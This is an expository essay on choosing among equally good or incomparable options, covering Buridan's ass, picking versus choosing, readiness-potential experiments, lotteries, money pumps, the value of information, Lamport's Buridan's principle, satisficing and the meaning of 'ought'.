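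A donkey between two equally good piles of hay can eat from the left pile, eat from the right pile, or stand still and starve. Standing still is by far the worst option, so the donkey ought to eat from one of the piles, even though it has no reason to prefer either. Likewise, whenever several options tie for best, an agent ought to choose one of them.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that a real donkey could still get stuck. Suppose that a donkey starting at either pile stays there, and that a tiny change in where it starts makes only a tiny change in where it is an hour later. As we gradually move the starting point from the left pile to the right one, the final position must also move from left to right without a jump. So from some starting point, the donkey is still between the piles after an hour, and the same is true of any other time limit. The range of such starting points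 may be far narrower than a hair, so this would almost never happen. Because the argument concerns only how the donkey might move, it gives the donkey no reason to stand still.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. People choose when their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they have no preference among the options. A shopper who takes one of many identical soup cans is picking. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that picking is often easier than choosing, and that government officials sometimes have good reason to pick.

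*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) describes two further cases from the 1977 paper, neither of which involves identical goods. In one, a person faces two doors that look the same, and there is treasure behind one of them. In the other, a traveller could compare hotels but books one without comparing them to save time. The soup cans are equally good, the doors are equally good only as far as the person can tell, and the hotels may not be equal in either sense. A pick can therefore matter a great deal, as it does for someone who has to press one of two unmarked buttons to save Greensboro.

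Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser explain how a shopper can pick one of several equally attractive cans without a reason to prefer it. The shopper's attention happens to settle on one can, and since no other is more attractive, the shopper has no reason to look further and takes it. Tossing a coin would not avoid the need to pick, because the shopper would first have to decide which can goes with heads. They could toss another coin to settle that, but at some point they would have to assign the outcomes without a reason.

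Some theorists object that a hidden preference always determines which can the shopper takes. For example, one can may be a gram heavier, or sunlight may make it stand out. Champagne replies that an extra gram does not make the can more desirable to a shopper who doesn't notice it or care about it. Telling the shopper about it would create a new choice without revealing how they made the old one. Champagne also rejects the sunlight example, arguing that adding such an influence turns picking into choosing. But that does not follow, because a cause need not be a preference. Sunlight may explain why the shopper reached for a particular can even if they would have taken another had the others been a penny cheaper.

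Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. On this account, al-Ghazali's man can take a date without a special power of the will. Leibniz can also keep the principle that everything has an explanation, provided that the explanation need not be a reason for preferring one date to the other.

### Brain activity before a pick

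In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked. A slow change in voltage at the top of the head, called the readiness potential, began before the moment when they said they had decided to move. Although the subjects had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, some scientists took the result to show that the brain decides unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding comes too late to matter.

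Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether the signal also appears before decisions that people make for reasons. They recruited 20 volunteers and analysed data from 18. Each volunteer rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they wanted to support them. The volunteers then saw pairs of organisations and pressed a left or right key, 360 times in all. In half the trials, the key selected which organisation might receive $1,000. In the other half, both might receive $500 whichever key the volunteer pressed. A lottery then turned one of the results into a real donation, which the volunteer's choice could affect only in the first kind of trial.

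Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart.

| Type of trial | Average time to respond | Share of responses that matched the earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, easy | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| Meaningful, hard | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary decisions but no reliable sign of one before meaningful decisions. In the last second before the key press, the voltage fell significantly in 14 of the 18 volunteers when the decision was arbitrary and in 5 when it was meaningful. A separate signal, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, did not differ between the two kinds of decision.

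Meaningful decisions took longer than arbitrary ones, which might have explained the difference in readiness potentials. Maoz and colleagues compared each volunteer's faster meaningful decisions (1.63 seconds on average) with the slower arbitrary ones (1.40 seconds), and the readiness potentials still differed. The evidence that the signal is absent before meaningful decisions is weaker. One of the six analyses was inconclusive on this point, and Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be present but much smaller.

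Maoz and colleagues explain the results with a model in which random fluctuations in brain activity add up until they cross a threshold and trigger a movement. If researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them, the fluctuations look like a steady build-up. In meaningful decisions, the values people attach to the options trigger the movement instead. The model fits the data, but Maoz and colleagues do not claim it is the only one that would.

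The experiment counts against some versions of the hidden-preference objection. In arbitrary trials, the volunteers chose the organisation they had rated higher only 52% of the time, so their views about the organisations had little or no influence. However, Maoz and colleagues had told them to ignore those views, and the volunteers may have had other preferences, such as for using one hand.

The arbitrary trials also differed from the meaningful ones in two ways, because the volunteers had no reason to prefer either key and had nothing at stake. Someone facing the two doors has no reason to prefer either but may win or lose a treasure. To test whether the brain prepares for such a pick as it does for an idle key press, researchers could offer people two organisations they value equally and give the full $1,000 to the one they pick. Even the hard trials did not test this, because the ratings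 in each pair were still a point apart.

### Coins, habits and other people

Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, which hands the selection to a device outside the chooser. The result of the toss gives the chooser something to act on that the options did not. In *God's problem of multiple choice*, Strickland (2005) uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's term "auxiliary motive" for what settles a choice between equally good options. Strickland argues, against Leibniz and Rescher, that such a motive would let even God choose rationally between two worlds when no world could be better than either.

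A habit, such as always taking the can on the left, saves the trouble of picking or of tossing a coin. Its main drawback is that other people can predict it. Suppose the police can watch only one of two exits and will catch Max if he uses that one. If they know that he takes the exit toward the crowd nine times in ten, they will watch that exit, and he will have only a 0.10 chance of escape. If he chooses by tossing a fair coin, he has a 0.50 chance whichever exit they watch.

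Max could also ask a friend to decide. If the friend knows more than he does, the advice is evidence and may show that the options were not equal. If the friend is coming along and prefers the door, pleasing the friend is a reason to use it. But if the friend has neither knowledge nor a preference, the friend can only pick, and Max is no better off than if he had picked himself.

Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from following a brute desire. A hunch, unlike a pick, involves some belief that the option is better. A brute desire is harder to classify, as when a person wants vanilla ice cream although nothing makes it better than chocolate. Some philosophers think that wanting it is itself a reason to have it. For those who disagree, Kay offers the explanation that it is rational to choose what one favours when one's judgements about reasons do not settle the choice.

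Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A shopper can justify choosing a particular can by saying what makes it better than the rest, but to justify picking it, they need only show that no reason they had, or could be expected to look for, favoured another can.

### Lotteries between equal claims

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have equally strong claims to it. If the goal is only to save a life, a surgeon may give it to either. But patients, unlike goods on a shelf, also have claims to fair treatment. Since the kidney can't be divided, the surgeon can use a lottery to give each patient an equal chance of getting it.

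A lottery also protects the patients from the surgeon's hidden preferences. A surgeon who tries to pick may tend to favour patients of a similar background, which matters far more than sunlight drawing a shopper to one can. For the same reason, Osterloh and Frey, in *Dealing With Randomness*, recommend that organisations select people and projects by lot after a careful first round, which keeps weak candidates out of the draw. They argue that this gives outsiders and new ideas a chance and works against corruption.

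Rescher thought that random selection was the only wholly satisfactory way to decide between equal claims, and that in less important cases people could do it in their heads. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), a review of a later version of the essay, objects that people show marked biases when they try to generate random numbers. Physical devices can be biased too, but the review describes a way to get a fair result from a biased coin. The kidney goes to the first patient if two tosses land heads then tails, and to the second if they land tails then heads. If both tosses land the same way, the coin is tossed twice more, and so on until the results differ. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each deciding result has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the patients have equal chances.

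The review also argues that a random draw may not prevent resentment, because the loser may still complain about bad luck. But the loser cannot say that anyone gave the other patient a better chance.

When nobody has a claim and nobody is trying to predict the result, a lottery adds nothing. If one option is worth a and the other b, and a lottery selects the first with probability p, the lottery is worth

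p × a + (1 − p) × b,

which is never more than the larger of a and b. It equals the larger value only if the options are equally good or the lottery is certain to select the better one. *Why Be Random?* explains that on the standard Bayesian picture of rational choice, people may therefore randomise only between options that look equally attractive to them. Even then, tossing a coin is no better than picking. If the goal includes treating people fairly, however, holding a lottery is a further option, and it can rank above simply giving the kidney to either patient.

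### Picks that add up to a loss

Picking is safe when the options are known to be equally good, but a series of picks among options that one cannot rank can go wrong.

Suppose Max plans to leave by the back door, with a 0.70 chance of escape and $2,100 saved. The crowd would give him a 0.50 chance of escape and $6,000 saved. He cannot rank the two, so he switches to the crowd. When he reconsiders the back door, the caretaker wants $100 to unlock it, so Max would save only $2,000. He cannot rank this against the crowd either, and he switches back. He now has his original plan minus $100, although he never switched to an option worse than the one he gave up.

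Max could keep doing this for some time. Suppose the weight he gives to escaping is still specified only as between 0.60 and 0.75, and the caretaker raises the fee by $100 each time Max comes back. After 20 rounds, Max would have lost $2,000. Using the door would then save him only $100, but the crowd would still not be the better option at every weight in that range.

This cannot happen in an exact tie, because the $100 fee would break the tie and give Max a reason to stay with the crowd.

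*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about how advanced AI agents will behave, credits this kind of sequence to Chang (1997) and notes that Johan Gustafsson (2022) discussed it. Some philosophers use such sequences to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. The essay objects that nothing forces the agent into the loss. Max could just as well have stayed with the crowd at the second switch. Quinn's self-torturer, by contrast, prefers each further turn of the dial to stopping.

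To avoid the loss, the essay proposes a rule that you never take an option worse than one you turned down earlier. Max may then switch to the crowd, but he may not go back to the door for less than $2,100. If "worse than" is transitive, the rule will never make him take the worse of two available options. If it forbids option B because he turned down a better option, A, it also forbids anything worse than B, since that is worse than A too.

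The rule could still forbid every available option. The essay rules this out by assuming that agents know which offers are coming and plan ahead, so they never enter a sequence in which every outcome is worse than something they could have had at the start. But people often lack such foresight. If Max gives up the door with $2,100 and the crowd then disperses, he can only pay the caretaker or stay put, and both are worse than the option he turned down. The rule should therefore apply only when it permits at least one of his remaining options. Otherwise, he should take the best of them.

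Another objection is that the rule makes the past matter too much. A newcomer who never had the chance to save $2,100 may use the door with $2,000, while Max may not, even though both now face the same two options. This looks arbitrary to anyone who thinks a rational choice depends only on the future. But if Max knew both offers were coming, he was choosing between whole plans. Switching twice was a worse plan than keeping the door, and the rule stops him from completing it.

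A simpler rule is to keep one's choice until something better comes along. Descartes similarly advised travellers lost in a forest to walk as straight as they can in one direction, even one picked by chance, because they will at least get out. If Max follows this rule, he keeps the door with $2,100 and never pays the caretaker. He does not need to remember what he has turned down, because each new plan must be better than his current one. However, he can no longer make harmless changes, such as moving to the crowd and staying with it.

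Neither rule requires Max to decide how much his money matters. If he gave escape a weight of 0.60, as Williams's proposal would allow, he would have to refuse the door even if the caretaker opened it for free. Under the essay's rule, he could still go back to the door with $2,100.

### Whether commitment creates a reason

Chang, who thinks that hard comparisons are often cases of parity, argues that people can do more than pick. When the reasons that come from the options themselves do not favour any one option, people can create a new reason to take one by committing to it. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. If neither career is better, on Chang's view the person can make the piano the better choice for them by committing to it.

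On Chang's view, a commitment can create a reason only when the other reasons do not settle what to do, so a person cannot justify a whim just by committing to it. Max cannot make staying put reasonable by committing to it, because both of his other plans are better.

It is harder to explain on this view why the new reason should last. If Max's will created it, he can apparently remove it by changing his mind. He could commit to the crowd and then commit to the door with $2,000. Each switch would now have a reason in its favour, but he would still end up $100 worse off. Commitment protects him only if he also has a reason not to abandon it.

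People often have such reasons. The pianist spends years acquiring skills that would be useless in mathematics, and teachers and family come to rely on the decision. These are ordinary facts about the options, and a goal-relative theory can include them without supposing that the will creates reasons. But these reasons build up over time, so they cannot explain why the pianist should keep to the decision on the first day.

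Ullmann-Margalit calls such large decisions "opting" and points out that they change what people believe and value. The person who lives with the result may therefore judge it by different standards from the person who decided. A pianist may be contented partly because years of music have changed what they care about, so their contentment does not show that music was the better option beforehand. A contented mathematician could give the same argument for mathematics. But such decisions are also very hard to reverse, so people rarely have the chance to return to a slightly worse version of the life they gave up, as Max returned to the door.

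Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people cannot justify their most fundamental choices with reasons, because every reason already depends on some set of values. Ben-Menahem replies that people can test their values by their consequences. People who gave up communism or life on a kibbutz usually objected first to its results and only later questioned the ideals that had drawn them to it.

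## When to stop looking for the best action

Before Max picks one of two routes that look equally good, he could try to find out whether one is better by watching the alley, questioning the caretaker or thinking for longer. Each of these takes time or money, so a theory that ranks acts by how well they further a goal should rank them along with the other acts.

Suppose you can play one of two games, each with a prize of $10,000. One gives you a 0.701 chance of winning and the other a 0.700 chance, and each game is equally likely to be the better one. If you pick without knowing which is better, your chance of winning is 0.7005 on average, which is worth $7,005. If you knew, you would play the better game and expect $7,010. Finding out which game is better is therefore worth at most $5.

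| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Play either game at once | $7,005 |
| Pay $3 for a perfect test, then play the better game | $7,007 |
| Pay $8 for a perfect test, then play the better game | $7,002 |

On your evidence, you ought to buy the test if it costs $3. If it costs $8, you ought not to buy it, even if nothing else would make you sure of playing the better game, because your goal is to have more money and playing the better game is only a means to that. Someone whose goal was to play the better game might pay $8 for the test, or even $800.

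An imperfect test is worth less. If it identifies the better game with probability r, it is worth (r − 0.5) × $10. A million trial plays of each game would identify the better one about 94% of the time, so they are worth about $4.40 to you, but at one cent a play they would cost $20,000.

The general rule compares what you can expect if you learn the facts first with what you can expect if you act now:

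value of perfect information = average value of the best act in each possible case − expected value of the best act on present evidence.

This is why Jill should accept a delay that loses up to 10 points to identify the cure. Information is worth nothing if it could not change what you do. If Max's chance by the back door is between 0.80 and 0.90, and the crowd gives him 0.60, he has no reason to give up anything to learn the exact figure.

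The value of knowing which action is better also depends on how often people will use the answer. If a million people are about to play one of the two games, knowing which is better is worth up to $5 million to them in total. A health minister may therefore be right to pay for a huge trial of two treatments that differ by 0.001, even though a patient who paid for a private test would be wasting money.

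### Limits of the rule

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will use it to maximise expected value. The proof assumes that getting the information does not change the options. If an officer sees Max peering into the alley, the door may become less safe.

The result can also fail for people who have only a range of probabilities. Suppose you can win $11 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth $0.50, so you should take it. Before you decide, someone offers to tell you whether the coin "matches" some unrelated claim, meaning that it landed heads and the claim is true, or landed tails and the claim is false. All you know about the claim is that its probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The chance of heads becomes the chance that the claim is true if you hear that the coin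 matches, and the chance that it is false if you hear that it doesn't. Either way, the chance of heads is now between 0.2 and 0.8, so the bet is worth anything from −$5.80 to $6.80. Someone who follows the worst-case rule will then refuse the bet, so they would do better not to listen.

Working out the value of information also takes time, as does working out whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. If every step needed a calculation to justify it, nobody could ever start.

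If you know roughly how much is at stake, you can limit the time you spend looking for the best action. If your time is worth $20 an hour, the $5 at stake in the two games justifies at most 15 minutes, including any time you spend deciding how long to spend. You can then rule out spending an hour without further calculation. If you don't know the stakes, you have to fall back on a habit or a time limit that has worked in similar cases. Stopping can be the right thing to do even if nobody has worked out that it is, just as a test can be worth its price to someone who has never heard of the rule.

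### Why close choices take the longest

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin noticed that choosing between two options gets harder as they become more equally attractive, although the choice then matters less. This is known as Fredkin's paradox. In the example of the games, if the difference falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the value of knowing which game is better falls from $50 to $5, but a reliable test needs about a hundred times as many trials. Each trial is therefore worth about a thousandth as much.

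The paradox applies when people know that the options are close in value. It doesn't apply when options look equal only because people know so little about them. If $10,000 is behind one of two identical doors, each door is worth $5,000 on your evidence, and finding out where the money is would be worth another $5,000. It would be foolish to open a door if you could first ask someone who knows. The paradox also doesn't apply to Max's choice between more freedom and more money. He finds that choice hard because he cannot rank the plans, and it may matter a great deal to him which one he takes.

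Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, report that people consistently waste time on choices between options they value almost equally. They used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favours one strongly enough. The evidence builds slowly when the options are close in value, so a person who always waits for the same degree of confidence spends longest on the choices with the least at stake.

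When time is limited, thinking longer about one choice can mean missing larger gains from thinking about others. Suppose nine more seconds of thought would raise your chance of choosing the better of two snacks from 0.5 to 0.7, and the better snack is worth 10 cents more to you. The extra thought gains you 2 cents on average. Suppose you also face other choices in which the better option is worth $2 more, and three more seconds on any of them would raise your chance of choosing it from 0.5 to 0.95. Each gains you 90 cents on average, so spending the nine seconds on three of these choices would gain you $2.70.

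Krajbich and colleagues improved people's results with a simple intervention. In later experiments, people used their time better when a cut-off ended decisions that took too long. The improvement is good evidence that people had been taking too long over the slowest decisions, but it does not show whether they were spending the right amount of time on the rest.

Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2016), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, tested whether people learn to decide quickly when little is at stake. Participants watched a canoe drift left and right and had to say which of two flags it would reach. Every half second, it was more likely to move towards the correct flag than away from it, so waiting made an answer more reliable. Participants gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones. Each of the 40 blocks lasted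 one minute, so a slow answer left less time for others.

In some trials, the canoe moved less consistently, which made the answer harder to find, and fewer points were at stake. A cue identified these trials in advance. The best strategy was to answer them quickly, on little evidence, and save time for the easy trials. Several participants never learned to do this. In another experiment, Khodadadi and colleagues removed the cue. The best strategy was then to require less evidence the longer a trial went on. Instead, participants tried to work out how hard each trial was and used that to decide how much evidence to require.

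The case for lowering one's standards over time also applies outside the laboratory. Bhui (2019) explains in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* that when people have thought for a long time without reaching a conclusion, this is a sign that the problem is hard and the options are similar in value. Someone who has compared two flats for a month can infer that neither is much better than the other, at least if they gathered plenty of evidence in that time.

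People also make worse decisions, on average, when they take longer, according to *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), an analysis of moves by chess players. But players think longest in difficult positions, where they would be likely to err anyway, so the average doesn't show that thinking longer harms the decision. In support of this explanation, extra time was associated with better moves when there was less uncertainty about which move was best, and with worse moves when the position was more complex. A chess player who stops early in every position would therefore miss some good moves.

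### Why no deadline is completely safe

If long deliberation is wasteful, people might adopt a rule such as "pick if you have not decided within a minute". This helps, but cannot guarantee a decision in time. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) generalises the argument about the donkey stuck between two piles of hay. According to the principle, nobody can guarantee that they will make a discrete decision within a fixed time if it depends on an input that varies continuously.

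In Lamport's example, a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross or wait for the train. A driver who arrives early enough is safely across before the train comes, and one who arrives after the train reaches the crossing is still on the near side. By the same reasoning as for the donkey, some arrival times in between must leave the car on the track when the train comes. A driver who arrives at one of those times starts to cross, hesitates, brakes and accelerates again.

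Stopping whenever you cannot decide whether it is safe does not solve the problem, because you then have to decide whether you can decide, and that also depends on a continuous input. The same problem recurs at the next level, as in the regress of calculations. Random disturbances do not solve it either. They make it impossible to deliberately balance a ball on a knife edge, but a disturbance is as likely to leave a randomly placed ball balanced as to knock it off.

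*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) shows mathematically that if a device behaves continuously and must make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs, some inputs will make it take arbitrarily long to decide. Computer engineers once doubted that their circuits could get stuck between 0 and 1, but Lamport thinks this probably made some early machines fail once or twice a week. Designers now give the circuit a little longer to settle, which makes failure extremely unlikely because the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time.

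The principle assumes physical continuity, which no experiment can establish, and Lamport says nobody knows whether it has ever caused an accident at a crossing. The practical lesson is to make it safe to decide slowly. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake before choosing a side, and might then sit there for some time but will not hit the tree. Max would do better to choose a route before the police enter the building than to rely on a last-second tie-breaking rule.

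### Satisficing as a way of searching

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for taking an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Jitendranath explains that in Simon's theory, satisficing is a rule of thumb that spares people's limited powers of reasoning. The philosopher Michael Slote later made the stronger claim that satisficing can be rational in itself, even when a better option is available and easy to find.

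Simon's kind of satisficing can be the best method for someone who wants the best result overall. Suppose you are selling a car, each offer is equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000, and each costs you $50 in advertising. If you already have an offer of a dollars, the average gain from seeking one more is

(10,000 − a)² ÷ 20,000.

Suppose you are selling something, each offer costs you $50 to obtain, and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000. If your best offer so far is a dollars, getting one more will improve on it by an average of (10,000 − a)²/20,000 dollars. You should continue while this expected gain is more than $50 and stop when it is less. The two are equal when a is $9,000, so you should accept the first offer of at least that amount. On average you will need ten offers, costing $500 in total, and sell for $9,500. If each offer costs $200, the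 threshold falls to $8,000 and you will need five offers on average.

The cost of searching and the range of offers determine when an offer is good enough to accept. A seller who accepts $9,000 knows that a better offer may exist, but looking for it would cost at least as much as it was likely to bring in. Choosing the best act from a list that includes searching therefore leads to the same behaviour as satisficing. Jitendranath objects that any threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary. That objection does not apply to the seller, but it does apply to Slote, whose threshold does not come from the cost of search.

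### Satisficing as a lower standard

Slote gives the example of a hotel manager who finds a stranded family outside late at night and offers them a free cabin. The manager takes the first suitable cabin on the list and does not check whether a later one would be nicer. Most people would call this kind and see nothing wrong with it. But checking takes effort, so Simon's version can explain the case too. To test Slote's version, suppose the manager is looking at two vacant cabins on the same line of the list and knows the family would prefer the second. It would be strange to give them the first for no reason.

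Ben Bradley strengthens the objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). If an act is permissible whenever its outcome is good enough, people are allowed to prevent a better outcome for no gain. Suppose an automatic payment is about to save ten lives, and an official cancels it and sends a smaller one that saves nine. If saving nine is good enough, the official has done nothing wrong, even though one more person dies and nobody benefits.

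A satisficer could add a rule against interfering, which would forbid the cancellation. But the rule would still allow an official with two buttons, one that saves ten people and one that saves nine, to press the second. A satisficer could instead permit the lesser outcome only if the better one would require some sacrifice from the agent. The official would then have to press the first button. Bradley argues that this reply also fails. If any sacrifice is enough, the official may let the tenth person die to avoid a trivial inconvenience. If the sacrifice must be large enough to justify the loss, then weighing the two already determines what is permitted, and the threshold for outcomes is no longer needed.

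In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell applies the threshold to effort instead. People must do as much good as they can with a reasonable amount of willpower, but need not exert themselves beyond that. Since saving ten people takes no more willpower than saving nine, the official must save ten. This meets Bradley's objection by still requiring the best act within the effort limit. The view limits how much morality can demand, but doesn't permit people to ignore a better act that is just as easy.

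Slote's view sounds more reasonable when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Someone who has had a good lunch may decline a free dessert they would have enjoyed. Critics usually answer that such a person also wants something else, such as moderation or a simple life, so declining best serves their goals as a whole. A person who wanted only enjoyment, and knew the dessert would add to it, would have a reason to eat it and none to refuse.

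### When every act has a better one

In every case so far, the satisficer could have chosen a best act, but sometimes no best act exists. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves forever. Suppose its quality is 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on. Whichever day the owner drinks it, the next day would have been better, yet never drinking it is the worst option.

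By Moore's definitions, no act here is a duty or even right, because each has a better alternative. None is maximal in Sen's sense either. The wine owner's ranking has no top, though it is not circular like the self-torturer's preferences. On Carrier's definition, each imperative to drink on a given day would be overridden by a better one. Clarke could not measure how wrong a day was by how far its result fell short of the best one, because there is no best result. Finlay's formula cannot be applied, because it requires every option to begin with the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

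The linguist Angelika Kratzer, who developed the standard account of "ought", gave a definition that does not assume there are best possibilities. Beebe (2017), in *Kratzer Semantics*, sets it out in detail. When every two possibilities can be compared, it amounts to Lewis's test, on which a person ought to do something if they do it in some outcome and in every outcome at least as good. Applied to the wine, it has these results:

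1. The owner ought to drink the wine on some day, because they do so on day 1 and in every outcome at least as good as that.
2. The owner ought not to drink it on day 1, because they wait in the outcome where they drink on day 2 and in every outcome at least as good.
3. The same reasoning applies to day 2, day 3 and every later day.

The owner can satisfy any finite number of these requirements but not all of them. A theory that requires the best action therefore forbids both drinking on any day and never drinking.

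Settling for "good enough" solves the owner's problem. If a quality of 50 is good enough, they can pick any day from the 50th onwards to drink the wine. The threshold is still arbitrary, since they would lose nothing by waiting until day 51. But Bradley's objection has much less force here, because anyone who ever drinks the wine gives up something better for no gain. The only way to avoid that is never to drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day. One can therefore accept satisficing when there is no best option and still reject it when there is one.

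The threshold is easier to defend if the quality approaches a limit. Suppose it is 100 − 100 ÷ n on day n. On day 100 it is 99, so an owner who stops then loses less than one point, however long they could have waited. If the quality rises without limit, there is no limit to what the owner could lose by stopping, whichever day they choose.

Real people can usually find a best day because waiting carries risks. If the quality rises by 1 a day but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, drinking on day n has an expected value of n × 0.99ⁿ. This value rises until day 99, stays the same on day 100, at about 36.6, and falls after that, so the owner ought to drink on one of those two days.

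### Whether "ought" means "good enough"

Beebe suggests including the lower standard in the meaning of "ought". Someone ought to do a thing if they do it in every possibility that is good enough, with context setting the threshold. One argument is that "ought" seems to come in degrees. In a variation on an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, we can tell a young man that he ought more to stay and care for his mother than he ought to join the resistance. That seems to imply two oughts, only one of which can concern the best act. Beebe also argues that we can first list several things a person ought to do, other things being equal, and only then compare them. If the best option has hardly any value, Beebe doubts that anyone ought to take it.

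People often use "ought" for the single best act. Beebe suggests that this may be because people expect speakers to give the most useful advice they can, but admits that the evidence is mixed.

The proposed definition does not fit the first argument. If caring for his mother and joining the resistance are both good enough, the young man does each in only some of the good-enough possibilities, so it is false that he ought to do either. Lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" adds possibilities, so it is harder for any one act to occur in all of them. The definition also needs a clause for cases in which nothing is good enough, because otherwise every act would trivially meet the definition and be something one ought to do. But with such a clause, a man whose two routes give him a 0.10 and a 0.05 chance of escape might have nothing he ought to do, although anyone advising him would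 recommend the first.

Oshima's *On Supererogation* starts from acts that go beyond what one should do. For example, Adam should visit his sick friend Bob. Cooking him dinner as well would be better, but it is optional. If "should" concerned only the best possibilities, Adam would have to cook too. Oshima proposes that someone should do a thing when it is the only way, among the alternatives under discussion, to make the situation good enough. By this test, Adam should visit Bob but need not cook, because visiting is enough.

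The proposal resembles Finlay's account of "must", on which one must do something if it is the only way to reach an end. Here the end is that things are good enough. Oshima distinguishes "must" from "should" by giving "must" a lower threshold. For example, a student must submit one paper to pass the class and should submit two to get a good grade.

In the next table, the value of Max's act is his chance of escape, and staying put gives him a 0.10 chance.

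| Chances by the door and through the crowd | What he ought to do if "ought" requires the best | If more than 0.50 is good enough | If more than 0.7005 is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | Use the door or join the crowd | Use the door or join the crowd | No option is good enough |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | Use the door | Use the door or join the crowd | Use the door |
| 0.701 and 0.700 | Use the door | Use the door or join the crowd | Use the door |

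The proposal handles ties well. With a threshold of 0.50, neither route is the only one that is good enough, so Max should take one of them but has no duty to take either in particular. Oshima also suggests that "you should do A or B" usually means that if you don't do A you should do B, and if you don't do B you should do A. This holds for Max's tie, and it blocks Ross's inference, because someone who should post a letter should not burn it if they fail to post it. Oshima admits that it is unclear how "or" gets this meaning.

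When both options are well above the threshold for "good enough", a difference too small to detect no longer creates a duty that Max cannot know about. But a threshold of 0.50 also makes it false that he should use the door when its chance of success is 0.80 and the other option's is 0.60, which is the kind of case where "ought" works best. Raising the threshold to 0.7005 makes that claim true again, but it also restores his unknowable duty to choose a 0.701 chance over a 0.700 chance. If the threshold always rose to just below the best available option, "good enough" would mean the same as "best".

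The threshold for a good enough act might vary with context, and Oshima allows the speaker's goals to affect it. In the miners case, Oshima suggests that sensible people adopt the goal of maximising the expected number saved. Blocking neither shaft is then the only act that is good enough. A health minister with the same goal should choose a treatment with a 0.701 chance of saving each patient over one with a 0.700 chance, if the evidence distinguishes them. If the minister's standard is only to save 65% of patients, either treatment is good enough, even after a trial has shown which one saves more lives.
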